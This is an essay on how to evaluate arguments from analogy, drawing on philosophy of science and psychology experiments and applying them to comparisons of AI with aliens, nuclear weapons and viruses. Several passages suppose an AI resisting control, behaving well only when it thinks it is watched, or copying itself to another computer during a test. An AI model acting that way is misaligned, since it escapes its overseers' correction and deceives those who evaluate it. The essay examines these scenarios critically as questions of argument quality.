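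In 1752 the French experimenters Dalibard and De Lor carried out the experiment Franklin had proposed and drew lightning from the clouds. In the laboratory someone charges the glass by rubbing it, but it was still unclear what does the rubbing in a cloud. Franklin first guessed that salt and water rub together in the sea, which sometimes glows at night. He began to doubt this when he could not make a mixture of salt and water glow, and found that even seawater stopped glowing after some hours in a bottle. He also heated a brass plate on an insulating stand and sprinkled water on it, to see whether the rising vapour would carry off some of the plate's electricity or leave some of the water's behind. He detected no effect. In 1755 he wrote that he was still at a loss about how clouds became charged.

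Franklin's list only had to justify testing whether points attract lightning, not prove that they do. Hesse's conditions also fit this standard best, since she had no theory of how much support an analogy gives. A comparison used to justify a policy without further testing has to meet a much higher standard.

### Russell's alien species

When Stuart Russell compared superior AI to an alien species invited to be our slaves, he said that it was "sort of like that", which leaves the sorting to the listener. One way of doing it is this:

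| Superior alien species (source) | Superior AI (target) | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds humans in ability | Exceeds humans in ability | Positive, by assumption |
| Is not human | Is not human | Positive |
| Comes because people want it to work for them | Exists because people want it to work for them | Positive |
| Evolved with no contact with humans | Learns from human writing, if developers train it as they train today's language models | Negative |
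| Has a history that humans did not control | Has a training process that developers choose and can change | Negative |
| Does not let humans copy or pause it at will | Developers can copy it and pause it, at least at first | Negative |
| Has concepts unlike ours | ? | Neutral |
| Has aims that conflict with ours | ? | Neutral |
| Does not stay in service | ? | Neutral, and the hypothetical analogy |

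The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody has met an alien. The source of an analogy is supposed to be the better-known case, as the electrical fluid was for Franklin, who had handled it. Here, every entry in the left column is either stipulated or remembered from fiction. It is hard to see how the comparison could meet Hesse's causal condition, because nobody has observed what causes an alien species to stay in service or to leave it.

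Russell could answer that he needs only one vertical relation, which is that beings who are more capable than their masters and want something else will not remain slaves. That may well be true, but the alien example only makes the claim vivid, and the evidence for it has to come from human history or from an argument about what capable agents do in general.

How much a known difference matters depends on the argument. If someone thinks aliens would rebel because their aims formed before they met us, then the fact that developers choose an AI's training process is an essential difference. Someone else may think almost any capable agent would resist control, because control interferes with almost any aim. In that case the origin of the aims matters little, and the argument depends on whether developers could still pause the system once it had reasons to stop them.

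### Whether a model's concepts are unlike ours

The item about concepts is the easiest neutral item to study because researchers can examine existing models. It also affects what people could do about the others, since they will have trouble instructing a system and checking its plans if they cannot follow how it divides up the world.

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. The individual numbers in two networks are not comparable, so researchers often compare which items lie close together. Huh, Cheung, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item i, they found its k nearest neighbours in the two models, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and averaged the overlap:

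alignment = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because they all learn about the same world. But the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two models shared roughly one in six nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real differences.

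Later work has both strengthened and narrowed this finding. Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the two models did not arrange texts in similar ways. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. When they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, though image and text models still placed the same items near each other.

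Agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people, since two aliens of the same species would also share concepts. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) compared models with people more directly. Du and colleagues showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. From these they extracted 66 dimensions along which the models seemed to compare objects. People could interpret most of these dimensions, which were also somewhat related to activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (Doerig et al., 2025) found that a language model's representations of scene descriptions could predict brain activity in people looking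 at the scenes.

Other results point towards differences. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a network trained to classify images. People relied mostly on what objects were and what they were for, while the network relied much more on how they looked. The two can give the same answer for different reasons, so they may disagree about an unusual image.

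AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is closer to Russell's alien in one respect, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human games did not seem to contain. After studying positions that illustrated these concepts, four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. So a concept can be new to humans and still be learnable. The result may not carry over to other people or domains, however, because four grandmasters are a small and exceptional group, and chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

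These studies don't settle whether "has concepts unlike ours" as a whole belongs in the positive or the negative analogy, but they break it into smaller claims. For everyday objects, some recent models make comparisons that resemble people's, which is evidence against the view that their concepts are alien. The resemblance probably arises because they learned from human language, so it may not extend to future systems that learn mostly by other means. The image classifier differs from people in a way that researchers can describe. The odd-one-out tests reveal little about concepts such as consent, harm or honesty, which matter more to alignment than how a model groups everyday objects.

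Even if an AI system shared all our concepts, it would not necessarily want the same things as people, so the next line of the table would remain open. A human enemy shares nearly all our concepts and may use them to predict what we will do. Shared concepts would still make it easier to tell a system what people want and to recognise a plan that they would hate.

### What the groups add to a mapping

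Gentner's rules would select many of the same lines in Russell's comparison, and would produce the candidate inference that an AI system, like the alien, would refuse to serve. Gentner also requires that an inference not contradict what people already know about the target, so her account uses the negative analogy to check the result. Hesse's groups record that knowledge for every line, including those that the present argument doesn't use, and can include facts about the target that have no counterpart in the source. For example, developers can run a thousand copies of an AI system and test each one differently. A method that only projects statements from aliens to AI would omit this fact.

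Which group an item belongs in depends on what people know at the time, so each entry should give the date, the kind of system and the evidence. Two people may also sort the same item differently. One may think the odd-one-out results show that AI has human concepts, while the other thinks they show only that it can imitate human answers. Once the item is written down, they can look for a test whose results they predict differently, such as whether a model applies "harm" as people do in cases unlike any in its training data.

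## Which likenesses support the conclusion

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on analogy, the philosopher Paul Bartha rejects the rule that support for a conclusion rises with the number of likenesses and falls with the number of differences, because it justifies too much. Counting is the obvious next step after sorting a comparison's features into likenesses, differences and open questions, and Mill came close to recommending it. He held that every resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable, unless we know that the resemblance is irrelevant.

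There is also no natural way to decide what counts as one likeness. Someone comparing an alien to an AI system could list only that neither is human, or could make the list longer by adding that neither is a mammal and neither has human grandparents.

### Swans and line segments

The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in 1964 that shows how badly counting likenesses can go wrong. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations share three logical properties. Every swan has the same colour as itself, and every segment is congruent with itself. If one swan or segment matches a second, the second matches the first. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

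Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups. By the counting rule, this gives some support to the absurd conclusion that congruent line segments gather in groups too. The two cases are alike in some ways, but those likenesses have nothing to do with why swans flock.

A richer match than this can also mislead. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica resembles present-day Mars more than ancient Mars. The match with present-day Mars is also more systematic, in Gentner's sense. But the extra likeness is the cold, which counts against the conclusion because it makes life harder. Antarctica's microbes therefore give more reason to expect life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

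### Bartha's articulation model

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes that a good argument from analogy must state a clear relationship that can be generalized. His account, the articulation model, begins with the prior association, which is the connection within the source between the likenesses and the further feature that the speaker wants to carry over. Unlike Hesse, Bartha does not require this vertical relation to be causal.

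The earlier argument from rectangles to boxes shows the steps. The prior association is a proof that the square has the largest area for its perimeter. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y equals some constant c, so the area A is:

A = xy = x(c − x)

The slope of this function is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2. Then y = c/2 as well, and the rectangle is a square.

The advocate next lists what the proof depends on, which Bartha calls the critical factors. These are the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and the theorem that locates the maximum of a function from its slope. The advocate then looks in the target for a counterpart to each factor. Boxes have formulas for volume and surface area. If the surface area is fixed, choosing two sides determines the third, so the volume depends on two lengths. Calculus has a similar theorem for functions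 of two variables.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, reduces the final check to two conditions. At least one critical factor must have a counterpart known to be present in the target (overlap), and no critical factor may have a counterpart known to be absent (no critical disanalogy). The argument about boxes passes, so it is plausible that the cube has the largest volume. A box can hold water and a rectangle can't, but this difference doesn't weaken the argument because the proof doesn't depend on it. The argument about swans fails before we compare swans with line segments, because nobody can state a connection between the logic of "same colour as" and flocking.

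One known difference can defeat an argument from analogy. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces a table in which Hesse compared the Earth with the moon. Both are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere, and the open question is whether the moon has people. Because people depend on air, adding more likenesses to the table would not help the argument that it does.

### How much a pass is worth

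An argument that meets both conditions shows only that its conclusion is a serious possibility worth investigating. Bartha defends this claim by imagining an earlier time when we knew no more about the source than we now know about the target. We would have been wrong to dismiss the further feature then, since the source turned out to have it. Our position with the target is the same in every respect that matters, so we should not dismiss the feature now either.

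Meeting these two conditions can show that a conclusion is "possible" in Barnett's sense, but not that it is "likely". One speaker might compare AI to a domesticated animal and another to an invading species, and both analogies could meet the conditions while predicting opposite things. Bartha's further stage ranks arguments by how strong the prior association is, how much of the source carries over, and whether other comparisons support the same conclusion. John Norton complains in *The Material Theory of Induction* that people still seem to weigh these factors against each other by inspection and intuition.

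### Four kinds of association

Bartha distinguishes four kinds of prior association, and each gives a critic something different to look for.

In a predictive association, the known features lead to the further feature, as the assumptions about rectangles lead to the square. A critic looks for a missing assumption or, if the association is causal, something in the target that would prevent the effect.

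In an explanatory association, the further feature explains the known ones. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that a tuning fork sounds at particular frequencies because of how it vibrates. Hydrogen gives off light only at particular frequencies, so some suggested that similar vibrations explained the light. A critic of such an analogy needs to find a better explanation. Suppose someone says that an AI system behaves well in tests for the same reason a driver slows down near a speed camera. The comparison is much weaker if the system behaves equally well when it has no sign that anyone is checking.

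A functional association concerns what something is for. Present-day potters in Peru who share a kiln put marks on their pots to tell whose is whose. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from the same region and inferred that these marks served the same purpose. Evidence that Moche potters never fired or stored their pots together would undermine this inference.

In a correlative association, features occur together and nobody knows why. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Only morphine had been known to do this, so he guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. Franklin's argument about lightning was also correlative. Such arguments are respectable, but critics have little to examine because nobody can say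 what the correlation depends on. Someone who relies on one in a dispute about AI should therefore expect to be asked for an experiment.

### Norton's local facts

Norton considers Bartha's account the best developed in the philosophical literature, but thinks it is heading in the wrong direction. Simple rules of analogy allow bad inferences, so philosophers add conditions, but the new rules have counterexamples too, and the cycle never ends. Requiring a causal connection doesn't stop it. Sound and water waves need a medium to carry them, and physicists inferred that light waves need one too, which they called the ether. That inference was wrong, even though the causal connection in sound and water waves was real.

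Norton argues instead that no general schema makes an inference from analogy good. Each good inference depends on a local "fact of analogy", a fact that covers both the source and the target. His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw through his telescope that bright points appeared in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grew until they joined it. In the same way, mountain peaks on Earth catch the morning sun while the plains are still dark.

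The fact of analogy is that the dark patterns on the moon, like those on Earth, are shadows formed by straight rays of sunlight. Once we accept this, geometry does the rest. Suppose that a ray grazes the moon's surface at the edge of the sunlit part and travels a distance d before it strikes a peak. If the moon's radius is R, the height h of the peak is:

h = √(R² + d²) − R

Galileo estimated that the highest mountain on the moon was about four miles high. Norton points out that the Earth was only a convenient comparison. Galileo could have used a person's head turning towards a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face. He could have been wrong to assume that nothing else on the moon, such as a dense vapour bending the light, could produce the same pattern.

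A second example shows how physicists evaluate a comparison. In the 1930s they compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid, which surface tension holds together. In a nucleus, the electric repulsion between protons works against this. The model implies that a nucleus becomes unstable as Z²/A approaches about 42, where Z is the number of protons and A is the total number of protons and neutrons. For uranium-238 the figure is 92²/238, or about 36, so it should split fairly easily. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the likenesses and differences between nuclei and drops, but they judged the model by comparing its predictions with measurements, not by weighing one list against the other. The predictions were good for the limit at which nuclei split but poor for their energy levels.

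### Bartha's reply, and Norton's answer

Bartha accepts that no universal logic of analogy exists and says that he never meant to supply one. He also agrees with Norton about Galileo. But he objects that people often reason by analogy before anyone knows a fact that covers both cases, and that the goal of the argument is to find such a fact. Mathematicians can see that the result about squares makes the one about cubes plausible before they have formulated a theorem for any number of dimensions. When physicists compared hydrogen to a tuning fork, they had no independent evidence that the two worked alike. They tested this hypothesis by looking for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light hydrogen emits.

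Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, replies that he is asking what makes an analogical inference good, not how scientists find good analogies, though he grants that Bartha's guidelines may help with the latter. His answer is that a good inference rests on a true fact of analogy, whether or not the scientist can state it, just as people can reason validly without knowing any logic. Without such a fact, the inference is a fallacy. Hydrogen's light comes from quantum jumps, not from vibrations like those of a violin string, so on his account the comparison gave no warrant for its conclusion, and he thinks that is correct.

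Bartha and Norton agree on more than the exchange suggests. Bartha asks whether a comparison deserves investigation, given what people know when they make it, while Norton asks whether the facts make the inference work. The physicists who looked for whole-number ratios were sensible to look, but would have been wrong to rely on finding them. But nobody could have applied Norton's standard at the time, because the relevant fact about hydrogen only emerged decades later.

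Under Bartha's standard, someone who compares AI to an engineered virus must write down why such a virus is hard to contain. Perhaps it copies itself faster than people can isolate the carriers. The speaker must then check whether AI systems have each feature that this explanation depends on, and say which ones nobody has established. Norton's standard requires a statement that covers both cases, such as "anything that copies itself faster than people can remove the copies will spread", and evidence that it applies to the AI system in question. With that evidence, the argument no longer needs the virus, just as Galileo's didn't need the Earth.

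Each demand is reasonable at a different stage. Bartha's suits a researcher deciding what to study. A legislator asked to impose a burdensome requirement should want to know how close the speaker can come to meeting Norton's, though laws sometimes have to be made before the facts are known.

### AI and nuclear weapons

The comparison of AI with nuclear weapons shows why the conclusion has to be identified before judging which likenesses support it. Hinton used the comparison to make the point that everybody would lose. Other people use it to propose an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The Institute for Law & AI's review warns that such models bring in tacit assumptions, including about whether the new organisation would be feasible. The comparison is thus used to support two different conclusions, that rivals would cooperate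 and that they could verify any limits they agreed on.

The argument about cooperation relies on the prospect of shared ruin. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders had reason to expect that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation, and neither side launched one. The association is predictive, since a side that expects an act to destroy both itself and its rival has a strong reason to hold back. Its critical factors are that the act would ruin both sides, that the people in charge expect this, and that they would lose less by holding back.

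Hinton assumes that the first factor holds for AI. The second is disputed, because a developer that believes its own system will obey it expects to win. So the comparison supports a conditional conclusion, that rivals would have reason to cooperate if they came to expect a shared loss. Even this conclusion needs care, because the superpowers refrained from launching nuclear weapons at each other but went on building them by the tens of thousands. With AI, the dangerous act may be building the system, and restraint in using weapons is poor evidence that rivals would refrain from building.

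The argument about verification relies on a scarce material that inspectors can trace, and AI chips are the usual counterpart:

| What nuclear verification relies on | Counterpart for AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | Training the most capable models needs very many advanced chips | Yes, at present |
| Producing the material takes rare, specialised plants | Making the chips takes rare, specialised factories | Yes, at present |
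| Inspectors can identify and measure the material by its radiation | A chip has no such signature, so inspectors need serial numbers, sales records or a signal from the chip | Only in part |
| Physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb | Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability | No |
| Copying a bomb's design does not produce another bomb | Anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it on far fewer chips than training took | No |

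Tracing is the item most likely to change. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips in breach of export controls, partly by relabelling them. Sellers' records evidently had not been enough to track the chips. That month Nvidia confirmed it was developing optional software that could show data-centre operators where their chips were. The software could help an honest owner prove compliance, but a smuggler would not install it, so a treaty would need a tracing method that owners could not opt out of.

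AI chips are scarce but only partly traceable. This gives some support to the claim that governments could verify a limit on the largest training runs, but hardly any to the claim that they could verify who is running a copy of an already trained model. A better argument for verifying large training runs may not need the nuclear comparison, since a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide.

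An advocate who wants to conclude that arms control for AI would succeed has to establish both relations, because either can hold without the other. Two governments might both dread an AI takeover and still have no means of checking on each other, or they might have a complete register of chips and no interest in a treaty. The two fields are also alike in a way that makes verification harder, since governments and companies in both keep their most advanced work secret.

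### When a difference defeats a precedent

Every target of an analogy differs from its source, so the common reply that AI is different needs as much scrutiny as the comparison itself. English and Scottish judges have long practice at this kind of scrutiny. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty of reasonable care to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. The duty depended on the harm being foreseeable and on the consumer having no chance to examine the drink.

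In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. A lift differs from a bottle of ginger beer in many ways, but none of them affected the reason for the duty. When a defective crane injured a workman, however, the court refused to apply the principle because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects, which removed part of the reason for the duty.

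By the same standard, pointing out that AI is different defeats a precedent only if the difference breaks the association on which the precedent relied. Suppose someone argues that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, so businesses will take decades to benefit fully from AI. The association is that owners had to replace machinery, redesign buildings and reorganise work before they got the full benefit of the new technology. A critic could reply that AI is intelligent and electricity isn't. That difference is enormous, but it doesn't by itself weaken the argument. A stronger reply is that firms can use AI on computers they already own, which removes much of the delay that came from replacing machinery. Reorganising work would still cause delay unless AI also makes that faster, which the critic would have to show.

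A second, more uncomfortable precedent is that states have held conquered peoples in subjection for centuries. The argument goes that people will likewise be able to control AI systems that would prefer not to obey. But the rulers' control depended on having more force and better organisation than their subjects. The precedent would therefore fail for a system that could outplan its controllers and act on its plans, though the fact that a system runs on silicon is no reason to reject it. Such a system is still in the future, and the precedent may hold for weaker ones, so a critic should say roughly which capabilities would make it fail.

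Without such a limit, no precedent could ever count, because someone can always imagine a system clever enough to get round any bottleneck or safeguard the precedent suggests. Under Bartha's conditions, a known difference in a critical factor blocks the argument, but a conjectured one leaves the factor open. The conjecture is a reason to have less confidence in the precedent and to investigate whether the difference is real. People who reject alarming comparisons have the same obligation. Someone who dismisses the nuclear comparison because AI is useful in peacetime has a fair point about cooperation, since restraint means giving up more, but that point doesn't address whether inspectors can find chips.

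A critic who breaks the association removes one reason for the conclusion but gives no reason to believe the opposite. If the history of electricity is a bad guide to AI, businesses might still adopt AI slowly because of regulation, cost or distrust.

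## What people infer when the mapping is left unstated

People who compare AI to something else rarely state the connection their conclusion depends on, so listeners have to infer a mapping. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the early 1980s, using analogies that involve electric circuits, invented creatures and a real war. Some of their experiments bear on Barnett's suspicion that comparisons lead people to believe things nobody has argued for.

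### Two pictures of an electric circuit

People often talk about electricity as if it flowed like water. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) asked whether people reason from water or only borrow its vocabulary. They needed problems that nobody could solve by swapping one word for another, so they chose circuits with two batteries or two resistors (components that limit current). The current through a circuit is I = V/R, where V is the battery's voltage, or push, and R is the resistance. Two components can be connected in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

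| Circuit | Current (one battery and one resistor give V/R) | If electricity is water | If electricity is a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | 2V/R | Stacked tanks double the height of the water, and so the flow | No clear counterpart |
| Two batteries in parallel | V/R | Tanks side by side leave the height and the flow unchanged | No clear counterpart |
| Two resistors in series | V/2R | Two obstacles reduce the flow | Two gates in a row let fewer people through |
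| Two resistors in parallel | 2V/R | Two obstacles seem to reduce the flow, which is wrong | Two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

The water analogy should therefore help people reason about batteries, and the crowd analogy should help them reason about resistors. One interviewee pictured pipes and wrongly predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd instead, the interviewee reasoned that two gates would let twice as many people through, and got the right answer.

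In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics solved the four problems and then reported how they had pictured electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed only the 15 who had used one picture throughout, of whom seven had used water and eight moving objects. The water group also had to show that they understood how tanks behave. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. Gentner and Gentner report this pattern as significant at the 5% level, but their F(1,13) = 4.53 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so those who already understood resistors may have found moving objects more natural.

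The second experiment assigned each of eighteen students a page that compared a battery to a tank, to a pump, or to a loudspeaker urging a crowd of mice through gates. The mice group did better on parallel resistors, with 93% of its answers putting the current through two resistors at or above the current through one, compared with 63% in the two water groups. The correct answer is that the current is higher through two. When a second task counted only that answer, the mice group's lead was too small to be statistically reliable.

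The prediction about batteries failed. Students who had learned about tanks answered 40% of the questions on the voltage of parallel batteries correctly, compared with 64% for those who had learned about mice, a difference that could easily be chance. Gentner and Gentner then found that the tank group had answered only 35% of the questions about water flow correctly, so they could hardly have carried the correct facts over to batteries.

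Someone who compares AI to an engineered virus relies on whatever the listener believes about viruses. A listener who thinks that antibiotics cure viral infections may conclude that a remedy will be available after release, when the speaker meant that there won't be one. The two could agree on every pair of items in the mapping and still draw different conclusions, so the speaker also needs to say what they believe about the source.

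### Which facts people carry over

Clement and Gentner (1991), in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, tested whether people prefer facts that belong to a shared causal system, as structure-mapping theory predicts. They invented the subject matter so that participants could not answer from prior knowledge. One story described the Tams, creatures that live on rock and grind minerals out of it with their underbellies. A Tam sometimes stops using its underbelly because it has exhausted the minerals in one spot and must move. It also cannot function on a new rock, because its underbelly has adapted to the old one.

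The second story described robots that gather data from planets with probes. The robots sometimes stop using their probes, and the probes cannot function on a new planet. Both facts match the Tams, but each version of the story gives only one of them a matching cause. In one version, the robots stop because they have run out of data in one place, and the probes can't function on a new planet because they are too delicate to survive the flight. In the other, the robots stop because their computers overheat, and the probes can't function on a new planet because they have adapted to one planet.

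Half of the 48 students in the first experiment read both stories in each of four such pairs. They rated how well each fact supported the analogy from 1 to 7, and the fact with the matching cause averaged 6.28, compared with 4.89 for the other. The remaining students read only the second story and rated how important each fact was to it. They rated the two facts almost equally, so neither was more striking in itself.

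In the second experiment, with 32 students, Clement and Gentner removed both facts from the second story and asked for one prediction. Students who had read both stories predicted the fact with the matching cause 53% of the time and the other fact 12% of the time. Students who had read only the second story predicted each fact 12% of the time. In a third experiment, 48 students had to work from memory of the first story, and they predicted the fact with the matching cause 53% of the time and the other fact 22% of the time.

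People look for a cause rather than copying whatever feature comes to mind, which is reassuring. But even though these stories stated the causes, some students inferred more than was in the text. In the first experiment, students chose the fact without a matching cause 20 times out of 96, and justified seven of those choices by citing a similar cause anyway. Some thought the robots were specialised for one planet, though the text didn't describe them that way.

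Seven answers are not many, but people are presumably more tempted to invent a cause when the speaker gives none. Russell did not explain in his remark why aliens would refuse to remain slaves, so two listeners who both expect AI to rebel may have assumed different reasons without noticing that they disagree.

### Hussein as Hitler

Before the Gulf War of 1991, supporters of military action compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, used this comparison to study how people complete a mapping when they are given only one pair. In the two days after the war began, 122 students in Los Angeles tried to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush. The researchers told them to answer as someone who thinks Hussein is analogous to Hitler, whether or not they agreed.

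Only 42 gave answers complete and conventional enough for the main analysis. They split between two mappings:

| | United States of 1991 = wartime United States | United States of 1991 = wartime Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush = Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush = Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Most students matched a leader and his country with another leader and that leader's country, and this choice affected their other matches. Among those who matched the United States with the wartime United States, half of the 16 who found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. Of the seven who matched the United States with Britain and found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, none chose Britain again, and most named France.

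A second experiment showed how easily a speaker can push people towards one mapping or the other. Seventy-six students read one of four short, accurate histories of the Second World War. After reading the one that emphasised Roosevelt and American supplies, 11 students chose Roosevelt with the United States and one chose Churchill with Britain. After reading the one that emphasised Churchill and the British war effort, two chose the American pair and 11 chose the British pair. The other two histories were written to separate the leaders from their countries, for example by stressing Churchill's personal role and America's national one, but 86% of the readers who gave clear answers still kept the leader and country together.

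These mappings could support different policies. Britain declared war after Germany invaded Poland, while the United States supplied the Allies for a long time and entered the war only after it was attacked. Two people could therefore agree that Hussein was another Hitler but disagree about whether America should fight at once. Spellman and Holyoak did not ask the students about policy, so their data do not show whether the mapping changed anyone's view of the war.

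Of the 122 students, the 39 left out of the analysis gave no counterpart for Bush, even though newspapers and television were full of comparisons between Hussein and Hitler. To them, the comparison may have meant little more than that Hussein was very bad and dangerous. I wouldn't be surprised if many people who hear "AI is like nuclear weapons" also take from it little more than that AI is dangerous. Those who do work out a fuller mapping can take an AI company to be a nuclear-armed state, which others must deter, or a contractor that builds bombs for a government, which can order it to stop.

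### Inferences that readers remember as text

People can also misremember an inference they drew from an analogy as something they read. *Representational Change and Analogy* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 2002) reports four experiments in which people read about one topic and then about a possible source for an analogy. Later they saw a list of sentences and had to say which they had read. Some sentences were old, some were new, and others stated inferences that the analogy supported but the text had never made. People who had read about the source wrongly recognised such inferences as part of the original description.

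Suppose a briefing says that an AI system copied itself to a second computer during a test, and then describes how a virus spread from a laboratory. A reader who mistook an inference from the analogy for a reported fact would remember the briefing as saying that the AI kept spreading, even though the briefing contained no false statement.

Readers may draw inferences from an analogy without noticing. Day and Gentner (2007) found that people used an earlier example to understand a later one with the same structure, but reported no awareness of doing so. The effect depended on how the parts of the two examples corresponded, so it was not only that related words came to mind more easily. Reading speeds suggested that people drew the inferences while reading rather than during the test.

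Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen (2005), in *Resistance is Futile*, tested whether people resist inferences they dislike, using an analogy between gay people and left-handers. Readers with more positive attitudes towards gay people judged the analogy sounder, but attitudes made no detectable difference to whether readers absorbed its inferences into memory. Thinking an analogy is poor may therefore do little to stop readers from misremembering what the text said.

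These readers did not necessarily change their minds. *False memory for analogical inferences* reports two experiments designed to separate memory of a text from beliefs about its subject, and concludes that the errors show a change only in memory. The second experiment gave the same result in a group that the researchers had checked for the expected inferences, so the readers had not simply failed to understand the analogy.

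This is only partly reassuring for anyone who shares Barnett's worry. A reader who wrongly remembers that a trusted briefing reported some fact thinks they have a reason to believe it, and may repeat it to someone who never saw the briefing.

### The dispute over crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, 2011) reports the best-known evidence that a metaphor can change opinions. Participants read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. The report called crime a beast in one version and a virus in the other, with identical crime statistics. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose policing and punishment, and less likely to propose social reform, than readers of the virus version. The gap in the first experiment was a little under 20 percentage points. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced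 them, and it had no effect when it came at the end of the report.

Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) challenged this in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* The original study had compared the two metaphors only with each other, so they added a version with no metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's preferences both before and after the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

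Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015, in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, that their original materials had become a poor measure because public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study. They collected new data on how people classified the policy options, ran two more experiments and found an effect again. They may well be right, but an effect that depends on up-to-date materials and careful wording is probably too fragile to explain why people hold the policy views they do. Most adults already have opinions about crime, so a single word is only one influence among many.

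A metaphor might have more influence on opinions about AI, because people have had less time to form them. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe and colleagues, 2020), researchers used different metaphors to describe a conversational agent to 260 people, while a hidden human operator kept its performance at the same level. People rated the agent more highly when the metaphor suggested low competence (a toddler, for example) than when it suggested high competence. Presumably the agent exceeded their expectations in the first case but not in the second. If so, a metaphor can push opinion in the opposite direction to the one its author intended.

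More recently, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions Affects What Mental Capacities Humans Attribute to Them* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short video that presented the models in one of those three ways. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models. However, a video has far more content than a single word, and believing that a model has feelings is very different from supporting a particular law. *From tools to thieves* collected metaphors that people already used, so it cannot show whether a metaphor shaped anyone's opinion or the opinion led them to the metaphor.

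### Whether stating the mapping helps

Science teachers have long faced this problem, because pupils take analogies too far. The educational psychologist Shawn Glynn developed a six-step procedure called Teaching-With-Analogies. The teacher introduces the new concept, reminds pupils of the familiar one, identifies the relevant features of both, maps the similarities, says where the analogy breaks down, and draws conclusions.

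David Treagust and his colleagues developed a shorter guide with three stages, called Focus, Action and Reflection. Before the lesson, the teacher considers what makes the concept difficult and whether pupils really know the familiar case. During the lesson, the class discusses how the two cases are alike and unlike. Afterwards, the teacher considers whether the analogy was clear and useful, and changes it for next time if necessary. The first stage would have revealed the problem with Gentner and Gentner's water tanks.

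In a lesson on electricity, a teacher might say that water leaks out of a cut pipe but current does not pour out of a cut wire. This resembles Hesse's division into likenesses and differences. Unlike someone arguing about future AI, however, the teacher already understands the subject being explained and can tell pupils exactly where the analogy fails.

The evidence that explicit mapping helps is encouraging but indirect. Gentner cites a 2019 study by Jee and Anggoro in which guided comparisons that highlighted the correspondences helped third-graders understand day and night. Clement and Gentner describe earlier work in which nine-year-olds transferred a plot to new characters more accurately when the story spelled out its causal structure. Adults who learned how one device worked as a connected system also needed fewer attempts to operate a similar one. Glynn and Takahashi (1998), in *Learning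 from Analogy-Enhanced Science Text*, found that pupils remembered more about a cell when the text compared it in detail to a factory.

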